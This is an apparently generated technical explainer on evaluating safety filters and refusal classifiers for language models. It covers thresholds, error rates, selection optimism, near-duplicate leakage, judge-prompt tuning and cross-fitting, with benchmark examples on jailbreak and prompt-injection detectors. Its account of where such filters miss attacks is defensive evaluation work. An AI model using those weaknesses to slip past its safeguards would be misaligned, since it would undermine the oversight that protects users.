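# Cross-fitted held-out evaluation of tuned safety filters and refusal classifiers

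## What is a tuned safety filter, and which data should score it?

A safety filter is a classifier that works alongside a language model and scores each prompt or reply for how likely it is to be harmful. Harmful text includes requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of its safety training) and injected instructions (commands hidden in a document that the model reads on a user's behalf). When the score passes a threshold, the filter flags the text and the surrounding software acts on the flag, for example by blocking the prompt, withholding the reply or sending the case to a human reviewer. Developers publish error rates for such filters, but the rates are hard to interpret without knowing which examples they were measured on and whether the developers had already used those examples to set up the filter.

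### From a prompt to a decision

OpenAI's free moderation service takes in a text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, along with an overall yes-or-no verdict. In its guide to the service, OpenAI uses "how to shoplift" as an example of the category "illicit". If that prompt's illicit score were 0.62, an application with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through.

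Scoring an input and deciding how to act on the score are separate problems. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a section of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares them to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to carry an umbrella. By default, scikit-learn predicts the positive class when its estimated probability is above 0.5, but the manual warns that this cut-off is a poor fit for most uses. A doctor screening for tumours would accept a much lower cut-off, because missing a cancer does far more harm than ordering a further test.

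Some filters give no usable score. Many are language models that work from written instructions, called the judge prompt. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes one such pair of models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which label text under whatever policy the user supplies. WildGuard, an open filter released by Rao, Han and colleagues in *WildGuard* (2024), answers yes or no, and the software company Mozilla.ai leaves the score field empty in its documentation page for the filter, also titled *WildGuard*. Even when a filter gives a score, it may be of little help. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a filter that reasons in text before it answers and puts 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to move a threshold. With filters like these, the wording of the judge prompt is the main thing left to adjust.

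Unlike a safety filter, a refusal classifier decides whether a model's reply is a refusal. Researchers use it to count how often a model refuses harmful requests or, by mistake, harmless ones. A harm score cannot replace it. Rao and colleagues show why using the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A reply that explains the command and a reply that declines to help with violence are both harmless, but only the second is a refusal. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a harm flag if it discusses the harmful content. WildGuard detects both harm and refusal, with separate answers for harmful prompt, harmful reply and refusal. A classifier that decides whether a system should refuse a *prompt* counts as a safety filter below.

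### Counting the errors

Suppose a team runs a filter on 1,000 labelled prompts, 100 of them harmful and 900 benign, with the threshold at 0.5.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection rate, is the share of harmful examples that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign examples that the filter flags, here 18 of 900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 98, or about 82 percent. F1 combines precision and recall. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.81. Accuracy is less useful, because a filter that never flagged anything would still be right on 900 of these 1,000 prompts.

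If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, the filter might catch 90 of the harmful prompts and flag 45 of the benign ones. That would raise TPR to 90 percent and FPR to 5 percent, and lower F1 to 0.77. A threshold together with the error rates it produces is called an operating point. Which operating point is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Teams choose a threshold by several rules, which disagree. F1 is highest at 0.5. *Youden's index*, which *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses for its standard threshold, maximises TPR plus the share of benign examples left alone, and is higher at 0.3 (0.90 + 0.95, against 0.80 + 0.98 at 0.5). The same paper also sets a "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so that the filter misses none of them. A common rule in deployment is to set a ceiling on FPR, say 1 percent, and take the lowest threshold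 that stays within it, which would rule out both 0.3 and 0.5. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) points out that the threshold with the highest F1 on prompts may not be the best for the whole system, where the aim is to leave the fewest harmful answers at a tolerable rate of wrongful refusals. This is because the language model behind the filter refuses some harmful prompts by itself, and a second filter may catch bad replies.

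Unlike TPR and FPR, precision and F1 also depend on how common harmful prompts are. If the filter in the table keeps its TPR of 80 percent and FPR of 2 percent, but only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 prompts yield 80 correct flags and 1,998 false ones. Precision drops from 82 percent to about 4 percent, and F1 from 0.81 to 0.07. An F1 score from a benchmark with a large share of harmful prompts therefore gives little idea of how many flags will be wrong in real use.

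AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold, and Google's *Classification* explains that the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three benign ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in seven of the nine possible harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A filter that ranks at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Halving all six scores leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then flags nothing, so a filter can have a good AUROC and a badly placed threshold.

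### What gets tuned, and on which data

Developers adjust a filter at several points. Training sets its weights, the internal numbers that turn text into a score. Developers decide when to stop training, usually by checking progress on examples set aside, and they pick the threshold. If the filter is a prompted language model, they also write the judge prompt, often in several versions. A team with several candidate filters keeps the one that did best. The prompt's wording is a fitted setting, just as the threshold is. Rao and colleagues, for instance, tried various prompts for GPT-4, their comparison judge, and kept the one that performed best. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) chooses both prompt and threshold on training data and applies them unchanged to the test data.

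Developers can use labelled examples in three ways. They use a training set to fit the filter's weights and a tuning set to make later choices, such as the threshold, judge prompt, stopping point and winning candidate. They use a scoring set only to measure the finished filter. *Datasets*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, recommends the same division under the more common names of training, validation and test set. Many papers on filters call the examples used to set a threshold a "calibration set".

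Every labelled prompt in the scoring set is one fewer for training or tuning. Harmful prompts with reliable labels are expensive, so it is very tempting to use the same ones twice. Cross-fitting eases the shortage by rotating which examples are used for tuning and which for scoring. Each example helps to tune some versions of the filter and is used to score only a version tuned without it.

The best-known mistake is scoring a filter on data that overlaps its training data, and papers sometimes disclose the overlap. *WildGuard* reports an F1 of 0.96 for its filter on WildGuardMix, the collection that supplied the filter's training data, and marks the figure with a contamination warning. On three other collections in the same table, the F1 is between 0.81 and 0.86. The overlap may not explain the whole difference, because the other collections also contain different prompts, but 0.96 is clearly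 the wrong F1 to expect on new material.

A company that buys a finished filter with frozen weights trains nothing, but it still needs labelled examples of its own, some to choose the score at which to act and others to measure how the filter performs at that threshold. The vendor cannot know whether the filter will guard a homework helper for children or a tool for security researchers, where a false alarm and a miss have very different consequences. The customary threshold of 0.5 is not a safe fallback either. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters on South-East Asian languages and cultures, notes that developers typically use 0.5 and reports that two well-known filters reached their best F1 at thresholds near 0.1. A threshold that works now may also need to change later. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and tells developers that rules built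 on its category scores may need recalibration.

### Why a published score can exceed performance in use

A filter can do worse in service than its published score promised for three main reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Selection optimism is the amount by which a score is inflated because the setting was chosen on the same examples used to score it. Suppose twenty judge prompts are each right on 80 percent of all possible cases. On 100 labelled cases, their scores will vary around 80 percent by luck, and if their errors are independent, the best will score about 87 percent. A team that picks that prompt will report 87 percent, but it will average 80 percent on fresh cases. The pessimistic threshold of *Beyond Red-Teaming* shows an extreme form of the same effect. The TPR on the harmful examples that set the threshold is 100 percent by construction, however weak the filter,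 and the next harmful prompt may well score below the threshold. The effect can also build up slowly. Google warns that test sets "wear out" with repeated use, because each time a team changes something after looking at the results, it is partly using the test set for tuning.

Near-duplicates across the split, meaning prompts that differ in wording or in one slot but share a template, a request or a source text, cause a different kind of error. They are common among jailbreaks because one successful template can be reused for hundreds of requests, and dataset construction adds more. For WildGuard's training data, Rao and colleagues paired each of 17,821 synthetic prompts with one refusal and one compliant reply, which makes 35,642 items. If those items had been divided at random, with 80 percent for training and tuning and 20 percent for scoring, about four in five of the scoring items would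 have shared an identical prompt with an item on the other side. The score would then partly measure how well the filter handles prompts it was fitted to, even though no item was used on both sides. Rao and colleagues drew their test set from a separate split. The usual remedy is to sort near-duplicates into prompt groups and keep each group on one side.

Machine-learning researchers call both problems leakage, meaning that information from the scoring examples has reached the filter before scoring. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) note in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that practitioners have long recognised leakage as a leading cause of errors in applications.

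A filter can perform worse on different kinds of prompts even without any leakage. Users write in other languages, ask about other topics and phrase their requests less tidily than the people or models who wrote the benchmark, and attackers change their methods once a filter blocks the old ones. Developers may also publish results on material unlike their own traffic. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company trains and tests its moderation model on both production and public data, but the results it publishes there come from public datasets available in September 2024. Scores can also differ widely between collections. Mozilla.ai's table for *WildGuard* lists an FPR of 1.2 percent on XSTest and 79 percent on OR-Bench, although both collections contain prompts that look dangerous but are meant to be harmless. Some of the gap may come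 from how the two collections label borderline requests, but a buyer who had seen only the XSTest figure would have had no warning of the much higher rate on OR-Bench.

Sample splitting, which keeps tuning and scoring examples apart, is designed to prevent selection optimism. If the scoring examples had no influence on the threshold, the judge prompt or the choice of filter, luck in those choices cannot raise the score. Splitting offers no such guarantee against the other two problems, near-duplicates and changes in the kind of prompts. A random split can put near-duplicates on both sides, and when both sides come from the same collection, the score won't reflect how the filter handles a different kind of prompt. We need evidence to know how much careful splitting helps with either problem.

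## How much does a filter gain from being scored on the prompts that tuned it?

For a single threshold, a short calculation gives the exact gain. For judge prompts and whole filters, the gain depends on how many candidates a team compares, how alike they are and how many prompts it has.

### A single threshold

Suppose a team has 200 benign prompts, all with different scores, and a false-alarm budget of 5 percent. To catch as many harmful prompts as possible, the team lowers the threshold until it uses up the budget, which puts it at the eleventh-highest benign score. The filter flags the ten benign prompts that score higher, so the measured FPR is 10/200, or 5.0 percent.

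A new benign prompt of the same kind, ranked with the original 200, is equally likely to take any of the 201 places. The filter flags it if it lands in the top eleven, because it then outscores the prompt that marks the threshold. The chance of that is 11/201, or 5.5 percent.

The argument works for any budget. If the threshold sits on the k-th highest of n independent benign scores, the filter flags k − 1 of them and the measured FPR is (k − 1)/n. The true FPR, the rate over all prompts of that kind, depends on which prompts the team collected. Over repeated draws, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whose mean is k/(n + 1). The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the ranking.

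| Benign prompts | Flagged | Measured FPR | Expected true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00% | 1.01% |

In every row, the gap between the expected true rate and the measured rate is a little under 1/n, the weight of one prompt. This gap matters most for strict budgets and small tuning sets, because adding one false alarm to a permitted two is a much larger relative increase than adding one to a hundred. With a budget of 1 percent and 200 prompts, the expected true rate is about 1.5 times the measured rate, and the filter has about a 68 percent chance of exceeding its budget.

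The optimism comes from lowering the threshold as far as the tuning prompts allow. If the team had stopped just below the tenth-highest score, it would still have measured 5.0 percent, and the expected true rate would have been about 10/201, which is also 5.0 percent.

The same reasoning applies to the "pessimistic" threshold in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, which is the lowest score of any known harmful example. That paper evaluates its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 benign records. If 100 harmful examples set the threshold, a new harmful prompt of the same kind has a 1/101 chance of scoring below all of them. The expected miss rate is then about 1 percent, although the rate measured on those 100 examples is zero.

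Rules such as Youden's index use both harmful and benign scores to choose a cut-off, so chance can inflate measured accuracy on both kinds of prompt. Medical tests that need a cut-off have the same problem. In *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*, Leeflang, Moons, Reitsma and colleagues (2008) simulated studies that choose the cut-off by Youden's index and then report accuracy on the same patients. When the test truly caught 84 percent of the sick and cleared 84 percent of the healthy, studies with 40 patients typically reported about 90 percent for both, and studies with 200 patients reported about 86 percent.

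### The best of many candidates

Most teams choose more than a threshold. Suppose a team compares 20 filters on 400 labelled prompts, each filter has a true accuracy of 90 percent, and their errors are independent. Each filter's measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will appear to be about 92.8 percent accurate, 2.8 points better than it is.

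The optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks faster with the number of prompts. Under the same assumptions, it is 0.8 points with two candidates and 3.8 points with a hundred. Going from 400 prompts to 1,600 halves it for any number of candidates.

Real candidates are rarely independent. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 give different verdicts only on prompts that score between them, so their measured accuracies rise and fall together. If every pair of candidates has scores with a correlation of 0.9, the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), which reduces it from 2.8 points to 0.9. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tries 91 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95 for each dataset, and most are nearly identical to their neighbours. Twenty judge prompts written in different styles may well produce more optimism than those 91 thresholds. Optimism also shrinks when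 one candidate is clearly the best, because the team would pick that candidate whichever prompts it had drawn.

The effect can be large when models are flexible and samples are small. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in Error Estimation When Using Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, generated artificial datasets whose two classes did not differ, so no classifier could beat a 50 percent error rate. They tuned two types of classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, and kept the settings with the lowest error. That lowest error was under 30 percent on 38 percent of the datasets for support vector machines and on 18.5 percent for shrunken centroids. On independent data, the chosen classifiers did no better than chance. Each error estimate came from data the classifier had not trained on, but taking the lowest estimate as the result introduced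 the bias.

Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that the effects of overfitting during model selection are often as large as the performance differences between learning algorithms. A filter whose developers tried fifty settings could therefore outrank an equally good one whose developers tried two, if each is scored on the prompts used to tune it.

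### Re-tuning the threshold for each dataset

*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor paper, shows how far scores can move when the threshold changes between benchmarks. It evaluates the vendor's own detector of jailbreaks and injected instructions, Gate, on 16 public datasets. The headline results use one threshold for all 16, which keeps the FPR over the pooled data to about 1 percent. To compare Gate with rival products, the paper also re-tunes the threshold on individual datasets so that Gate's FPR matches the one a competitor published for that dataset.

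| Dataset | Prompts | F1 at the common threshold | F1 after re-tuning | FPR matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 125 | 80.2% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| ilion-bench | 400 | 74.6% | 83.6% | 7.9% |
| deepset | 662 | 90.8% | 91.7% | 1.2% |

Selection optimism is probably a small part of these gains, even though they are largest on the smallest dataset, where one would expect it to be strongest. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they choose the matched threshold on the same rows they score it on, which they call "double-dipping" after Cawley and Talbot, and say that this slightly overstates F1.

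BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in material such as emails, shows why. The two F1 values are consistent with, for example, 100 attacks and 25 benign prompts, with no false alarms at either threshold. The filter would then catch 67 attacks at the common threshold and 85 after re-tuning. With 25 benign prompts, a threshold set at the highest benign score has an expected true FPR of 1/26, or about 4 percent, even though the measured rate is zero. That is roughly one false alarm in a fresh batch of 25, which would lower F1 from 91.9 to 91.4 percent. The TPR needs no correction, because only benign scores set the threshold. On this reading, half a point of the 11.7-point gain is selection optimism, and nearly all the rest arises because BIPIA's attacks score lower than attacks elsewhere, so a lower threshold catches more of them.

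On ilion-bench, some of the gain probably comes from tolerating more false alarms. The re-tuned score there was measured at an FPR of 7.9 percent, above the 1 percent limit that Goehausen and Sousa chose because users start to ignore or bypass a detector that raises more false alarms than that.

The paper also selects which results to report. For each dataset, it checks competitors from best to worst until it finds one where matching its published FPR would improve Gate's score, then reports the re-tuned figure for that competitor. If every match would lower the score, it reports nothing. All three gains in the table are therefore positive by construction and cannot show what re-tuning does on an average dataset.

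The threshold policy can also decide which system wins. At the common threshold, Gate trails a rival system called ILION by 10.5 points of F1 on ilion-bench. Elsewhere the paper gives Gate's F1 on the same 400 prompts as 84.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 83.7 to 85.5. The score ILION reported for itself, 85.2, lies inside that interval, so under the paper's rule the comparison is "within noise".

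Splitting each dataset in half would show how much of a gain is real. For BIPIA, a team would choose a dataset-specific threshold on one half of the prompts, then apply both it and the common threshold to the other half. Any advantage the dataset-specific threshold keeps on the second half comes from a real difference in where BIPIA's threshold should sit. If the advantage was larger on the first half, the excess estimates the selection optimism. The team can then swap the halves and average the results. BIPIA has so few prompts that a single split would give a very rough estimate, so averaging over many random splits would be better.

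Even the real part of the gain requires tuning on the right kind of traffic. A company whose filter mostly processes emails might be able to use a BIPIA-like threshold, but one whose filter receives a mix of all 16 kinds of prompt has to use something closer to the common threshold.

### The judge prompt is a setting too

When a language model acts as the filter, rewording its instructions can change the error rates more than any plausible threshold shift. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with four different judge prompts on 10,054 prompts from three benign datasets and three datasets of injected instructions (indirect injections).

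| Judge prompt | TPR on injections | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Each prompt gives a single operating point, and a team cannot adjust gradually between them. Which prompt is best depends on the selection rule. The security-analyst prompt has the highest Youden's index. A 5 percent ceiling on the false positive rate selects the prompt with worked examples, and a 1 percent ceiling selects the one that names the threat. Fomin also tried a fifth prompt that asked the model to reason step by step, but dropped it because the model's answers to adversarial inputs ended before reaching a verdict.

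Luck cannot explain gaps this large on more than 10,000 prompts, so selection optimism would be tiny if a team picked one of the four on these data and reported its score there. A more serious risk is that the winner's error rates depend heavily on the type of text. The security-analyst prompt flagged 40.6 percent of OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 91.1 percent of the benign emails in BIPIA. A team whose tuning set contained no emails could easily choose this prompt without learning that it flags most benign emails.

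Prompt wording also affects comparisons between filters. Fomin's own detector, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, reached a TPR of 68.2 percent at an FPR of 3.4 percent. Its TPR was 22 points higher than that of the judge with worked examples, at nearly the same FPR. Against the judge with only the plain instruction, the lead would have been 57 points. Researchers who tune their own filter carefully but give the competing judge an unrevised prompt can report a large advantage that has little to do with the underlying models.

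Some judge prompts have less visible settings, such as which letter stands for which answer. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu asked four language models to choose option A to flag a text or option B to leave it alone, and tested each model on three benchmarks. Rewording the policy left the dominant type of error (too many false alarms or too many misses) unchanged in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Swapping the two letters reversed it in four, all involving Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. A team that tries both letter orders and keeps the better one has tuned the filter, even if it thinks of the order as formatting.

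A team can also average the scores from several prompts instead of picking one. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* compares averaging with selecting the prompt that has the highest TPR within an FPR limit on the training data. It uses 15 prompts that ask models whether an image is unsafe. On the test images, the two approaches catch almost the same share of unsafe images at a 10 percent limit, with a difference of 0.09 points and an interval from −0.97 to 1.18. At limits of 1 and 5 percent, the selected prompt catches more. Averaging also takes 15 queries per image, so choosing a prompt on separate data looks like the better option here.

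### How published benchmarks set the threshold

Benchmarks that compare filters choose each filter's operating point in different ways. Many use the filter's default verdict. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) does this for most of the 14 filters it runs on 79,331 samples. DuoGuard, which outputs probabilities, flags a sample when any of its twelve risk categories exceeds 0.5.

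Harsh and colleagues' treatment of Qwen Guard shows that default verdicts still leave room for tuning. This filter answers "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and a two-way comparison requires counting "controversial" as either safe or unsafe. Counting it as unsafe raises Qwen Guard's recall from 46.8 to 84.0 percent and its F1 from 61.3 to 75.6, and moves it from tenth place to first in a ranking by recall. They justify this choice partly by the higher F1 on the benchmark itself. With so many samples and only two options, almost none of the gain is due to chance. The comparison is still uneven, because Qwen Guard is scored at a more sensitive operating point while Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which miss most of the harmful samples, stay at their defaults. A lower threshold or a stricter policy prompt might have moved them up the ranking as well.

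The same benchmark uses another threshold to label most of its samples. These come from RealToxicityPrompts, which gives each text a toxicity score, and the benchmark labels a text unsafe when its score exceeds 0.5. Harsh and colleagues justify 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but their full results show a peak at 0.5 for only three of the 14 filters, and the five top-ranked filters all score higher at 0.4. F1 would be a poor guide anyway, because lowering the label threshold to 0.4 raises the share of unsafe samples from 55 to 79 percent, which by itself tends to raise F1.

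Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, likewise converts each filter's own answer into safe or unsafe and states no score threshold. Several filters need a policy from the user. Artificial Analysis wrote one for each such type of filter and published the full text. It used the same wording on all three test datasets, which rules out per-dataset tuning. But the article doesn't describe earlier drafts, so readers can't tell whether Artificial Analysis revised the wording after seeing results on the same prompts.

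Tuning a filter's threshold for each dataset can be sound if the tuning examples are separate from the test examples. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* picks the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set, which gives 0.33, 0.38 and 0.15 for three datasets. Even then, the results describe a filter fitted separately to each dataset. Some filters have little to gain from such tuning. In the tests of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, changing the threshold barely affects the general-purpose model Gemma-3-it 27B, which tends to flag too much at every threshold.

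Published results often omit the operating point. In the competitor results that Goehausen and Sousa collected, F1 and recall are the most common metrics and FPR is the rarest. They also trace Lakera Guard's advertised FPR of 0.1 to 0.2 percent to an internal benchmark for which the vendor had calibrated the filter to each customer. Other researchers measured 12 and 17 percent for the same product on two public sets of benign prompts. The prompts differ as well as the calibration, and the account comes from a Lakera competitor. Still, a buyer who saw only the advertised figure could not tell what tuning it assumed.

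Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a software library that gives many filters a common interface, is designed to stop readers from comparing such scores directly. According to its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the library treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. An F1 at the best threshold therefore cannot appear in the same column as an F1 at 0.5. But none of the five fields is specifically for the data used to choose the threshold, so two scores marked "optimal F1" could count as comparable even if one developer chose the threshold on a separate tuning set and the other chose it on the test prompts.

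## How does cross-fitting keep tuning and scoring apart?

The split-half check suggested above for BIPIA is cross-fitting with two folds. Using more folds increases the share of the data used to tune each threshold.

### A filter with frozen weights

Suppose a team has bought a finished filter and has 500 benign and 500 harmful prompts of its own. It wants to find the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR at or below 1 percent and to know what error rates to expect. Cross-fitting takes six steps.

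1. Run the filter once on every prompt and store the scores.
2. Shuffle the prompts and divide them into K folds with the same share of harmful prompts in each. With K = 5, each fold holds 100 benign and 100 harmful prompts.
3. Set one fold aside and choose a threshold on the other four, using the same rule that will set the final threshold.
4. Apply that threshold to the fold set aside and record which prompts the filter flags.
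5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other folds.
6. Put all 1,000 decisions into one table and calculate the TPR and FPR from it.

The filter runs only 1,000 times, and the rest is sorting and counting. If the team wants to choose among 20 judge prompts as well, step 1 takes 20,000 runs, and in step 3 the team picks the judge prompt and the threshold together. This works only if the team fixes the list of 20 in advance. An engineer who rewrites the judge prompt after reading the filter's mistakes has used every fold for tuning, and rotating the folds afterwards cannot undo that. A team that works this way should write its judge prompt on one set of examples and keep another set unread for scoring.

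Step 6 pools the decisions because a single fold is too small to show whether a filter meets a 1 percent false-alarm budget. With 100 benign prompts in a fold, one false alarm uses up the whole budget. A filter whose true FPR is exactly 1 percent raises no false alarms on about 37 percent of such folds, one on another 37 percent, and two or more on the remaining 26 percent, so a 2 percent FPR on one fold is no reason for concern. In the pooled table, each false alarm adds only 0.2 percentage points to the measured FPR.

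Choosing the threshold on 100 benign prompts would be worse still. The threshold would be the second-highest benign score, and replacing either of the top two prompts with an ordinary one would lower it to what had been the third-highest. The expected true FPR would be 2/101, about twice the budget, by the Beta calculation in the previous section. Step 3 avoids this by using four folds, where the budget allows four false alarms.

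### A filter whose weights are trained too

If the team trains the filter itself, it needs an inner split so that it can choose the threshold on prompts the filter wasn't trained on. A filter usually separates harmful prompts from benign ones better in its training data than in new data, so benign training prompts get unusually low scores. A threshold that flags 1 percent of them would be too low and would flag more than 1 percent of new benign prompts.

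1. Divide the prompts into K folds.
2. Set one fold aside, and divide the remaining prompts into an inner training set and an inner tuning set.
3. Train the filter on the inner training set.
4. Score the inner tuning set with the trained filter and choose the threshold there.
5. Apply the filter and its threshold to the fold set aside, and record the decisions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other folds, training a new filter each time, and pool the decisions.

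Pooling decisions rather than scores is important here because the five filters have different weights, so a score of 0.6 from one may mean the same as 0.4 from another. AUROC has a related problem because it compares the scores of harmful and benign prompts directly. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) point out in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only pairs in the same fold, which adds noise that grows with the number of folds. A frozen filter scores every prompt with the same weights, so a team can compare all pairs.

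### Other ways to split the same prompts

The table shows how four methods would use 1,000 labelled prompts to train a filter, set its threshold and score it.

| Method | Prompts per training run | Prompts that set each threshold | Prompts scored | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 60/20/20 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Ordinary 5-fold cross-validation, one threshold set on the pooled scores | 800 | 1,000, the same ones it is scored on | 1,000 | 5 |
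| 5-fold cross-fitting, 85/15 inner split | 680 | 120 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Nested cross-validation, 5 outer and 5 inner folds | 800, or 640 in the inner folds | 800 | 1,000 | 30 |

The simplest method is a single split. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses one for its detectors of injected instructions. For each detector, it picks the threshold with the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign prompts) on a validation set and keeps it for the test set and several sets of unfamiliar prompts. The main advantage is that the scored filter can be deployed as is, with the same threshold. The drawback is that the scoring set is small, which makes the score noisier. For a filter that is right 90 percent of the time, 200 prompts give a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, while 1,000 independent prompts would give 0.9. The paper averages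 its results over three different splits, which reduces the noise from the split itself.

Ordinary cross-validation scores each prompt with a model that wasn't trained on it, but a threshold chosen afterwards on the pooled scores is still tuned to those prompts. This is harmless if the final score comes from other data. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which describes an alarm for models that turn harmful during training, sets its alarm level this way. It trains on two random seeds at a time, predicts the third and pools the predictions. A level of 5 percent scored best, at 93.6 percent on a variant of F1 that favours precision, but the paper adopts 6 percent, which scored 93.4 percent and missed fewer dangerous cases. The 93.4 percent is needed only to choose the level, because a separate test that leaves out whole datasets measures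 how well the alarm generalises.

Nested cross-validation replaces the inner split with a second round of cross-validation inside each outer round. The team can then set the threshold using 800 prompts instead of the 120 that the 85/15 split provides, which matters a great deal when the budget is 1 percent. Each outer fold requires six training runs, five to produce the inner scores and one to fit the final filter. If the team also compares ten training settings, the total rises from 30 runs to 255. These runs take little compute for a small classifier that reads precomputed features, but a lot for a fine-tuned language model. If the filter's weights are frozen, the team doesn't need the inner folds to get usable scores, because the filter hasn't trained on any of the prompts.

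The number of folds to use depends mostly on training data and compute. O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of a cross-validated score into a part due to which examples the team happened to collect and a part due to random splitting. K-fold designs score each example once and train on each equally often, which to a first approximation removes the splitting part. Drawing many random splits independently adds noise because some examples are scored more often than others by chance. In the same approximation, the variance of K-fold cross-validation does not depend on K. These results cover AUROC and metrics that average over examples, such as squared error, but not F1, which is a ratio of counts.

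### Where the name comes from

The term "cross-fitting" comes from econometrics. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) estimates a single number, such as the effect of a policy on an outcome, while adjusting for many other variables. A machine-learning model learns how those variables affect the outcome, and the researcher estimates the policy's effect from what the model leaves unexplained. If both steps use the same observations, the model fits some of their noise, which biases the estimated effect. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore learn the adjustment on one half of the data, estimate the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. In a simulation with a deliberately overfitted adjustment, using all the data for both steps clearly biased the estimate, and two-fold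 cross-fitting removed the bias.

Much of their practical advice applies to filters. They found that four or five folds worked better than two, because the model trains on more data. They generally prefer solving one equation over all the folds to averaging separate estimates. The equivalent for a filter is to calculate precision and F1 from one pooled table, since a fold with few flags can produce an extreme precision by chance. Because a different shuffle gives a slightly different answer, they recommend repeating the procedure with several random partitions and reporting the median estimate.

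The statistical guarantee that Chernozhukov and colleagues obtain is harder to apply to filters. Their estimating equation has a property called Neyman orthogonality, which means that small mistakes in the adjustment have almost no effect on the final estimate. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this property and cross-fitting together let researchers calculate standard errors as if they had known the adjustment exactly. A filter's FPR lacks this property, so a threshold that is a little too low makes the FPR too high by a corresponding amount. A filter team also has to ship its threshold, whereas the economists can discard the fitted adjustment once they have their estimate.

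### What the pooled score describes

Cross-fitting with five folds produces five thresholds, and the team may deploy one that differs from all five. The pooled error rates estimate how well the procedure for choosing a threshold performs on average when a team applies it to a sample of about this size.

Suppose the team with 500 benign prompts applies its 1 percent rule to all of them. The rule allows five false alarms, so the threshold sits at the sixth-highest benign score and has an expected true FPR of 6/501, or 1.20 percent. Scoring it on the same prompts would give 1.0 percent. The cross-fitted thresholds are each tuned on 400 prompts and have an expected FPR of 5/401, or 1.25 percent. Cross-fitting therefore removes the selection optimism but slightly overestimates the final threshold's expected FPR, because it tunes on fewer prompts.

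The pooled FPR cannot show whether the team's final threshold was lucky, because it is statistically independent of that threshold's true FPR. The five highest-scoring benign prompts always count as false alarms, because at most four prompts from other folds can outrank any of them. Whether the sixth, seventh and eighth are also flagged depends only on how the shuffle spread the top prompts over the folds. The pooled count will therefore usually be between five and eight, or 1.0 to 1.6 percent, however good or bad the filter is. The final threshold's true FPR depends on which 500 benign prompts the team collected, and in nine samples out of ten it is between about 0.5 and 2.1 percent. The pooled TPR is more informative, because harmful prompts are not used to set this kind of threshold.

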